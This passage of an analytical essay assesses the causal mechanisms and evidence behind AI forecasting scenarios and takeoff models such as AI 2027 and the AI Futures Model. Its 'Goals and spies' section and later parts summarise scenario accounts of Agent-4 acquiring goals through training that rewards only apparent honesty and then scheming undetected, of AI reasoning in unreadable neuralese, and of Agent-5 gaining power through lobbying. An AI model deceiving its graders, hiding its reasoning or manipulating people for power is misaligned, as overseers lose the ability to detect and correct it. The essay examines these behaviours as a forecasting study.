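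Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the scenario's prose, defends this link in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* against the objection that experiments need more chips. He replies that the same researchers would still get more done if they thought faster. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and the same chips, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers are better evidence that AI helpers would speed up research than of how much they would.

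The forecast has three more milestones after automated coding. For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI, and then shorten that time using the multiplier.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 |
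| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | n/a | December 2027 |

The dates nearly follow from these inputs. In the story, the multiplier is 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rises by a steady percentage between those dates, the five months from March to August contain about 4.4 years of research at the human pace, and the first gap requires 4. The three months to November contain about 24 years, and the second gap requires 19. The last month contains about 70 years, short of the 95 required. The story therefore runs a little ahead of the forecast at the end. The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028.

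Some of the arithmetic is less consistent. The story has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 doing the work of 50,000 top human coders. According to a footnote, each superhuman coder uses about eight copies, so 200,000 copies would match about 25,000. The error hardly affects the plot, since by then extra coding labour adds little.

The inputs are consistent, but they are extremely uncertain and may be wrong. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". These links reach level four on the five-level scale because they have parameters, but few of the values come from data.

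It's also hard to picture what the highest multipliers would involve. According to a footnote in the story, anything above about 25 requires AI that chooses experiments better than the best humans do. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a 2,500-fold speed-up into four gains, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement: AI might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each one, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment.

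Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a different route to Agent-5. Ordinary training improves a model through small changes, so it can get stuck with a clumsy design that no small change improves. In their scenario, Agent-4 works out how its own network computes and rewrites much of it as cleaner code, which includes, for example, a near-perfect calculator. This explains how an AI might get past the limits of ordinary training, but they don't estimate how large the gain would be.

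### Goals and spies

The scenario explains in surprising detail how Agent-4 gets its goals. A model first learns to predict text, which teaches it to imitate many kinds of author. Safety training then gives it one stable character, that of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. After that, long training on difficult tasks rewards success, but outside a few checkable areas the graders can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. The model's idea of honesty gradually loosens. It also learns to gather information and resources as a means of helping, and over time gathering them becomes a goal in itself.

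Each stage has an activity that leads to the next, as Machamer and colleagues require of a mechanism. By that standard, this link is more complete than the one from trend lines to automated coding, although it has no numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals early human-level AIs would have, and say they picked one hypothesis to be concrete. They find it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about humans to some extent. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch its scheming, although the scenario reaches the choice between its two endings only because somebody does.

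The corresponding link in the slowdown ending is much weaker. Safer-2, the first aligned model, comes from a training method that "actually incentivizes the right goals and principles". That phrase is a filler term for the step that human survival depends on. An appendix lists techniques the method might include, such as having AIs debate one another and spending 40% of the training budget on alignment instead of 1%. AI 2027 also describes how researchers would find the method, by training many flawed models and reading their thoughts to see what went wrong. It doesn't explain why the search succeeds within about three months.

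The theft of Agent-2 has the most concrete mechanism. Spies with an insider's credentials copy the model in 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes each, from 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a visible spike in traffic, and finish within two hours. The consequences are also fairly specific. By August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%, and DeepCent is two months behind. DeepCent's multiplier is 10, which OpenBrain reached in June, so the multipliers are consistent with the two-month gap.

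A two-month lag puts a side further behind as research speeds up. At the story's research multipliers, it equals almost three years of human-pace research in August and about seven years in October. Leaders on both sides believe that such gaps will decide who is militarily stronger, but the story does not state how large a gap would be decisive.

### Votes and treaties

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements to the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. None covers how governments make decisions. The political parts of the story rely more on expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments. The exercise starts in the story's April 2027, after an American company has automated coding and China has stolen the company's model. Players can test what governments might do next, but not whether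 events would get that far.

The committee's vote is the weakest step in AI 2027's causal account. Six of the ten members vote to continue in the race ending and six vote to slow down in the other, so the endings differ by two votes. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown to public pressure and fear of misalignment, but both are also present before the vote in the race ending. An interventionist would ask what change would turn two votes. Stronger evidence against Agent-4, a larger American lead or a different chair might do so, but the scenario gives no reason to prefer one of these answers.

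The race ending of AI 2027 came from asking what would happen next, while the slowdown ending came from asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. The second approach is a reasonable way to look for a path to safety, but it doesn't show how likely a government is to take that path.

A treaty between the United States and China raises a similar problem. In the race ending, China offers major concessions, and the President refuses because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, the two countries are level, but they still don't reach a deal because neither wants to be seen giving in. Since the governments fail to agree both when America is ahead and when it is level, its lead can't determine whether they reach a deal. In both endings, superintelligent AIs eventually negotiate one.

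Kokotajlo and colleagues are much more specific about how a treaty would work. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, or tamper-resistant hardware could report what the chips are doing. A hidden data centre with 5% of the original computing power could do research at only about 5% of the speed. They say the main obstacle is political.

The table lists grades for the main links on the five-level scale. These are judgements, and another reader might move some of them up or down a level.

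| Link | Cause | Number | Where the reasons are | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips → larger training runs | Growing production and better designs | 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute (500 on the story's own figures) | Compute supplement | 4–5 |
| Larger runs and new methods → automated coding | Recorded human work, two breakthroughs | Time horizons doubling every 4 months | Timelines supplement, appendices | 5 for numbers, 2 for causes |
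| Automated coding → faster research | Coding takes almost no time, but experiments still do | 4 to 5 times faster | Takeoff supplement | 4 |
| Faster research → superintelligence | Better choice of experiments, AI redesigning itself | 118 years of human work in 9 months | Takeoff supplement, appendix | 4, with enormous ranges |
| Training → unintended goals | Graders reward the appearance of honesty | None | AI goals supplement, appendix | 3 |
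| Theft → China stays close | Insider access to 25 servers | Two-month lag | Security supplement, appendix | 3 |
| Warning signs → committee vote | Fear of China against fear of the AI | 6–4 either way | Story only | 1 |
| Rivalry → no treaty | Pride, distrust, confidence in winning | None | Story only | 1–2 |
| Superintelligence → robot economy | Converted car factories build robots that build factories | Doubling in about a year | Appendix | 3–4 |

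The technical links have far more numbers than the others. The goals link has few numbers but a detailed chain of causes, and the political links have few numbers and little causal detail.

AI 2027 argues for part of its account of the robot economy and assumes another part. It argues that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might copy itself about as fast. It also assumes that superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. Alexander is sceptical of this assumption. The American government asked Ford for a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber every hour. Alexander sees why superintelligence might do better, but has doubts about cutting the three years to one.

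### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a simpler approach in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective compute. More computing power and better algorithms had each been adding about half an order of magnitude a year. He added a third source of progress that is harder to measure. He called it "unhobbling", and it includes changes such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think.

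Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

The growth rates came from data, so that part of the argument was well specified. The step from effective compute to ability was an analogy with human schooling, which doesn't explain why the next few orders of magnitude of compute should add as much ability as the last few.

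Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of the leading AI project by 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from similar trends, but in their race ending, OpenBrain remains a company with a government contract and a joint committee. Neither scenario includes a variable that determines when a government steps in, so nearly the same technical forecast can lead to different political ones.

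### Ten endings

*AI 2027* follows one path that forks near the end. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them by whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete. The scenarios run from Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits, to Takeoff.

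The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidate parameters that could affect major policy decisions, then cut them to nine by removing those it considered mainly causes or mainly effects of the others. It defined most parameters precisely enough to check. For example, a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The Centre removed sudden takeoff, meaning a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, because its main effect is to make misalignment more likely. Readers interested in takeoff need an explanation of its speed, but the Centre treats that speed as an assumption and sets it aside.

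They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't lead to large-scale misuse. They considered such futures possible but less relevant to policy. That is sensible for planning, but the finished set isn't evidence that open models usually cause disasters.

The Centre decided what happens in each scenario first, then chose numbers to match. The compute used in the largest training run initially grows 3.5-fold a year in Takeoff and 2.5-fold in Plateau, where the growth also slows more quickly. These rates are useful for comparing the scenarios, but the events don't depend on them, so a reader can't change a growth rate and see a different outcome.

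Within a scenario, the causal chain can still be fairly explicit. Both endings of Plateau depend on a huge training run in 2027 by a fictional company, FrontierAI. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people get used to modest but helpful AI. In the other, the run succeeds, and rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods. Four months later, a competitor releases an open model of similar ability. By December, a group has removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. This chain reaches level three because it gives the causes in order and includes some of the delays between them.

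The successful run fits awkwardly with the scenario's assumption that AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling despite massive increases in computing power. FrontierAI also uses a new training approach, which may be what breaks through the ceiling, but the scenario doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra computing power.

The Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* are not independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence for either. The Centre consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts, and used the compute projections from *AI 2027* as a benchmark.

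### Getting governments to follow Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments make a deal, a course the AI Futures Project calls "plausible enough to aim for". Humans fail to reach a deal in either ending of *AI 2027*, so the main thing to look for in the newer scenario is what changes their minds.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement admires how the scenario works through each step, but thinks it leaves its political assumptions unstated. By 2028, its political leaders apparently see AI and competition with China as a single problem. The commenter doubts that politicians think this way, and argues that without that belief they would have no reason to pursue a deal. The commenter also asks why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies, since they are unpopular and existing law might allow it. The question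 is fair, because in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the President uses such a law, the Defense Production Act, to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

A consultant whom the project paid to criticise its drafts objects more generally that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast presented as a recommendation, so readers can't tell which events it presents as desirable and which it includes only for realism. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and humans hand over control in 2040. *AI 2040* might include that pace because it seems desirable or because nothing slower seems politically possible. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to support the plan.

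Hopeful scenarios have a problem of selective optimism, because an author has to decide which obstacles disappear and which remain. *AI 2040* has the two governments manage an unprecedented treaty while still deeply distrusting each other. The consultant thinks this may be backwards, because fear of what AI would do to domestic politics could make both governments cautious well before superintelligence, and a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. Describing a race as the default could also help cause one.

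The consultant also thinks the authors accept a sharp takeoff too readily, since AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores. The authors' side has replied mainly to this point. It sympathizes with the criticisms in general but denies that the team accepted fast takeoff uncritically. It argues that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one. Defenders also point to appendices on how plausible and desirable the policies are, and to a section on the handover.

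The reply is reasonable about speed, but it doesn't explain why the governments would negotiate. Better evidence for a fast takeoff would give them a stronger motive to slow down together, but also to race each other. Recommending Plan A requires showing why they would choose to slow down.

### What stories catch that equations miss

Stories are still useful despite these gaps, because writing one can reveal causes that a modeller would overlook. For example, neuralese would appear in a growth equation only as an increase in algorithmic efficiency, but in *AI 2027* it also makes the AI's reasoning unreadable. Researchers who suspect Agent-4 therefore have only circumstantial evidence, and the committee can plausibly ignore them, which makes it harder for anyone to stop.

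The slowdown ending even quantifies the research speed lost by requiring an AI to reason in English. Agent-4 speeds up research 70-fold, while Safer-1, which has this requirement, speeds it up 20-fold. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that if the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in readable English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This claim is interventionist because it identifies one thing to change and predicts the direction of the result.

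In another example, the government responds to the theft by requiring security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they might leak information. OpenBrain also keeps its best models secret, so the public and most of the government fall further behind in understanding what AI can do. These measures, meant to slow China down, therefore remove some of the people most likely to notice a problem. They also delay everyone else's response.

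AI 2027 reports that tabletop exercises and the demand for concrete detail gave its writers a much better sense of the strategic situation. They had to describe what Agent-5 does, rather than write that a superintelligence would somehow find a way to win, and its methods turned out to be fairly ordinary lobbying and office politics. AI 2027 argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. If that is right, doubts that AI could ever have superhuman powers of persuasion do not reveal a flaw in the story.

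Each added detail also makes the whole path less likely, so the interactions are more useful as hypotheses than as predictions. Some could be measured before a takeoff. For example, an AI company could train two otherwise similar models, one that reasons in readable English and one that doesn't, and compare how much each speeds up the company's research.

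## How much mechanism do compute-centric takeoff models state?

Readers of a compute-centric model can change a number and rerun the calculation, whereas readers of *AI 2027* can't work out how much later automated coding would arrive without a breakthrough they doubt. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates that takeoff would last about 12 years if AI did nothing to speed up research or the economy, and about 5 years if it did. Comparing the two estimates comes close to answering the interventionist question of what would happen if researchers lost their AI assistants but kept their chips.

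### From investment to automation

Davidson measures takeoff over an earlier period than most forecasters do. The period starts when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

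Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, those rates depend on how much work people and AIs put into the improvements. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the equations, which are partly based on economists' models of automation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own parameters.

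The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run. It is the product of software quality, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Look up the share of tasks that an AI trained with that much can do.
3. Add the AI's work to what people do in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy.
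4. Calculate how much software, chips and spending grow as a result, and start again.

Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can do about 6% of tasks, and that investment then speeds up. Each year after that, developers triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run, until the share reaches a cap. Total spending on chips doubles about every three years.

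For the third step, suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research. People can then put twice as much effort into the other half, so output at least doubles. Output rises further if AI does far more work on its half than people did, but the human half eventually becomes a bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for how well one kind of work substitutes for another, the limit is a factor of eight. With the same guess, automating a share $x$ of tasks multiplies output by between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^3$, which is 1.25 to about 2 for 20% of tasks and 4 to 64 for 75%.

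Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the gap in effective compute between two levels of AI capability by the rate at which effective compute grows. His best guess is that AI able to do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so closing this gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more careful treatment of investment raises the estimate to 12 years, and including AI's own contribution lowers it to 5. In 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

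The equations state every link, but the numbers in them come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Link | Davidson's number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research → cheaper computing power | 5 doublings for each doubling of cumulative research spending | Fit to historical data |
| Software research → better algorithms | 1.25 doublings for each doubling of cumulative research spending | Fit to historical data, with a "shaky" estimate of spending |
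| Effective compute → share of tasks | 10,000-fold increase from 20% to 100% | Comparisons with language models and brains |
| Automation → faster research | 2 to 8 times faster at 50% of tasks | Weakly relevant economic evidence |
| AI's promise → investment | Faster growth after 6% of tasks | Guess |

The estimate of a 10,000-fold gap relies heavily on judgement. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. He gets only about two orders of magnitude by "extrapolating heroically" from the finding that people with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. He settles on four and considers anything from one to eight plausible. In his sensitivity analysis, this gap is the second most important parameter for the length of takeoff, after the total compute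 needed to train human-level AI, which is at least as uncertain.

Still, the model produced a result that would be hard to get from a story. If the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute and so starts helping with research earlier. The slower takeoff that some people hope for, because it leaves more time to prepare, would therefore also start earlier.

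### What newer inputs give

The median date for full automation in Davidson's simulations was 2043, ten years earlier than in *Bio Anchors*. A single run with Davidson's best-guess parameters gave about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now feels late.

Changing two inputs to match evidence from the end of 2024 makes full automation arrive much earlier in that run. The first change is to raise the growth in leading models' effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, which alone moves the date from 2040 to late 2034. The second is to assume that AI could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implies that full automation needs several thousand times less compute than Davidson thought. Alone, this moves the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and the average over more and less aggressive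 versions is around 2030.

The same equations give 2040 or 2028 depending on the inputs, so the mechanism alone does little to determine the date. The growth rate is measured reasonably well, but the 2.5% is much less certain, because nobody can directly observe the share of tasks that AI "could readily automate", and the same evidence seems compatible with anything from 1% to 10%.

The Full Takeoff Model is also less useful for the later period that most people mean by takeoff. Davidson expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. Software was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the labour improving it more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. He mentions that experiments or training runs lasting months could delay this, but this period was not his main focus.

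### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, covers both periods. It also tracks progress in effective compute, but it relies on measurements of what AI can do instead of comparisons with brains. It uses the same equations in all three of its stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The inputs are human coders, computing power to run AI coders, and computing power for training and experiments. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones left to people slow overall progress. Extra coders also get in each other's way, so by default quadrupling coding labour only doubles the effective amount. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company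 can run. The stage ends with the Automated Coder.

The second stage automates research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get research effort. Lifland's median estimate was that a 99.9th-percentile researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. How long this stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automated, and how quickly that taste improves. Progress is slow at first because AI replaces only the researchers with the worst taste. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary.

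In the third stage, AI does all the research. The inputs are now AI labour, AI taste and computing power. AI becomes superintelligent during this stage, which ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

### Can better taste sustain a takeoff by itself?

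Coding matters less and less in the third stage, because a company with unlimited coders still has a limited number of chips for experiments. A fast takeoff then depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Software efficiency $S$ grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times \text{research effort}$$

where $\beta$ again measures how much harder improvement becomes. Suppose that computing power and coding stay fixed, and that taste doubles $m$ times for each doubling of effective compute. Research effort is then proportional to $S^m$, and the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. Successive doublings get faster if

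$$m > \beta$$

The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Its condition has the same form as the comparison of $\lambda$ with $\beta$ after full automation, except that the researchers get better instead of more numerous.

With Lifland's parameters, the condition held in 38% of simulations of the December version. In 17% of them, doublings sped up at least as much as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the median case, each doubling of the uplift from AI took 20% longer than the last, so taste alone could not sustain the acceleration.

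The median case is fairly close to the threshold, though. In these equations, doublings that lengthen by 20% imply that $\beta$ is about 26% larger than $m$. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that his median for the parameter that sets how quickly AI's taste improves was 2.1, while Kokotajlo's was 3.0. Kokotajlo's value is 43% higher, which is enough to move the median case past the threshold if nothing else changes. Lifland calls this by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

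Nobody had good measurements of research taste, so Lifland based his estimate on an analogy with how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led him to raise the estimate to 2.3 by August 2026. Readers can see exactly where this number enters the mechanism and how much depends on it, but the evidence for it is still thin.

Takeoff can be fast even if $m$ is smaller than $\beta$, because the company keeps adding chips and coding still contributes something. It can also be slower than the condition suggests. Until August, better algorithms in the model improved AI immediately. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run, so new algorithms take effect only after training. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. It also makes the model more useful to governments, since anyone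 can now use it to estimate the effect of a policy that reduces training compute.

METR's eight-parameter alternative gives some idea of which details matter. It treats taste as part of the same continuum as coding, leaves out superhuman taste, and assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research. Its median date for 99% automation is still mid-2032, and Thomas Kwa, who built it, concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This gives some support to the larger model's forecast of when automation arrives, but it doesn't test the account of what happens afterwards, because Kwa removed the part of the mechanism that produces the fastest takeoffs.

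### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The December version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in time horizons until AI reached the horizon the milestone requires. Nobody knows what that horizon is. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of it from three years to one after seeing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median was 125 years. He thinks replacing human coders requires higher reliability and longer tasks than Kokotajlo thinks it does, and he says he doesn't fully understand part of Kokotajlo's reasoning.

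This 125-fold disagreement moves the milestone by only 14 months because both authors expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. At a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the extra seven doublings would take more than two and a half years.

It is also hard to tell when the milestone has been reached. A commenter points out that no company really has to choose between losing its human engineers and losing its coding AIs, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether the milestone had passed. The person who replied agreed that this was a weakness and asked for a better idea. The model uses a more exact definition, in which an Automated Coder using 5% of the company's computing power would be as productive without human coders as today's human coders would be without AI.

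In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of dating the milestone. One relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The project extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is mostly a sign of what the project wants to predict rather than a cause of it. It also depends on prices and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers.

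The other method uses coding uplift and gets the most weight of the three. In the full model, uplift follows from the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Today's uplift, its growth rate, and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty determine when AI could do the coders' work alone. This method doesn't require a guess about what time horizon or revenue AI would have reached by then. It is also the most closely connected to the mechanism.

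All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds striking because he chose the parameters without calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on one bad measure. But the methods aren't independent, since the same people chose the parameters for all three and each method uses the same compute projections. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

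### Working the uplift model

The simple version has three parameters, and anyone can run it on a calculator. It assumes that the extra speed AI provides grows exponentially. This extra speed is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

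Kokotajlo considers 1.04 a rough lower bound for today's uplift, based on a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks the study understates the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, uplift minus one has to rise from 0.04 to 19, or about 8.9 doublings. That would take about 45 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2030.

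| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 45 months |

The threshold has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where nobody knows whether the threshold is one year or a hundred. Today's uplift matters more, especially near 1. The difference between 1.04 and 1.2 changes the forecast by almost a year, though an engineer might not notice it.

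The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date. Kokotajlo's estimate starts from surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthens the estimate to 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sense that growth is slower.

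He argues that even if staff overestimate their uplift, the surveys would give the wrong growth rate only if that bias had also grown. But the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. With only two data points, this difference could change the estimated doubling time considerably.

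The simple model, like the trend in time horizons, doesn't include causes, so it can't show how a chip shortage would change the predicted date. The full model can, because in that model effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do and therefore how quickly uplift grows.

### What the model leaves out

The full model doesn't represent data separately. It assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so a shortage of good training data never slows progress in the model. It also leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which GATE, an economic growth model, does include. Lifland thinks that modelling data would probably make the forecast for automated coding a bit later, and that modelling automated chip research and production would make the forecast takeoff faster.

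Halstead, the third forecaster, adds that AI's unreliable judgement or poor alignment may hold back coding. If companies can't improve judgement and alignment as quickly as technical skill, uplift may grow more slowly. Halstead also notes that the model's projections of compute and labour date from December 2025, and now expects more spending on AI than those projections are based on.

Governments don't appear in the mechanism either. The forecasts describe what happens if AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project made this condition clear only in August. Its earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts were adjusted for slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming no slowdown.

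Because of this condition, anyone who wants to know when the Automated Coder will arrive has to add an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last. The condition also makes the forecast harder to refute, because if the milestone comes late after governments restrict training, someone has to judge how much of the delay the restrictions caused.

### Adjusting the output by judgement

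The forecasters all adjust the model's output before publishing it. Davidson had already "eye-ball adjusted" his own results. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, because progress might jump, and lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general to allow for delays in deploying AI. The median rose only from 2.9 to 3 years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 to 20.

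In December 2025, Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates back by a year, though his intuition was that automated coding would arrive sooner than the model's date. By August he mostly accepted the model's date for the Automated Coder, but moved it one month earlier to account for how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. He also adjusted the takeoff forecast to be faster.

Lifland adjusts the model's results to make automated coding later and takeoff faster. In December, his parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of data. About a quarter of the wait in his forecast came from this adjustment rather than the model's equations. He has some reason to trust such adjustments. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, while he had said 2030, which he now thinks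 looks more accurate. But the milestone hasn't arrived, so the two dates can only be compared with his current opinion.

Lifland's adjustment to takeoff was more consequential. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, and he raised it to 60%, which moved the median from more than three years to less than three. His main reason was automated chip research, chip production and growth in the wider economy. The model includes none of these, so its equations leave out the deciding cause of his forecast that takeoff will take less than three years.

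Even so, readers can use the model to see how much the judgement contributes. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In the AI Futures Project's comments, Lifland traced the difference by putting his own parameters into Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland's doubling time for time horizons moved the milestone from June to October 2028, and adding his required horizon moved it to December 2029, almost exactly where his own version had it. These two parameters explain about 17 months of the two-year gap. The rest comes from adjustments outside the model, where Lifland describes the biggest disagreement as "a pure vibes-level difference".

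Two people who read *AI 2027* and disagree about when coding will be automated can't account for their disagreement in this way. But choosing the model's parameters takes a lot of judgement. The choice between a required horizon of 1 year and one of 125 years isn't much more objective than a hunch about the date, even though the horizon appears in an equation. Judgement enters both before and after the calculation, and only the calculation itself is fully explicit.

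Adjustments can be more or less explicit too. Kokotajlo "just eyeballed" his takeoff distribution in December, while Halstead wrote down a rule in August. For each simulation, Halstead picks a maximum takeoff length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for automated chip research. There is also a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, because real research may contain unmodelled delays. These numbers are guesses, and Halstead adjusted the date of the Automated Coder less systematically, lowering the chance of its arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because 70% felt too confident. But if someone halves the growth of computing power and runs the model again, they can apply the takeoff rule to the new results without asking Halstead, whereas Kokotajlo would have to look at the new curve and draw another one.

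## How much mechanism do economic growth simulations state?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjusted their takeoff estimates by hand, partly because their model leaves out automated chip production and growth in the wider economy. Economists have equations for both. Most of their models divide production into many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, and AI moves tasks from people to machines. How much this raises output depends on how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

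In an economy with three equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, the tasks replace each other poorly. If AI does a hundred times as much of the first task and nothing else changes, output only doubles. Even an unlimited amount of the first task raises output to at most 2.25 times its original level. With unlimited amounts of the first two tasks, the limit is nine times. The limit disappears only when AI can also do the third task.

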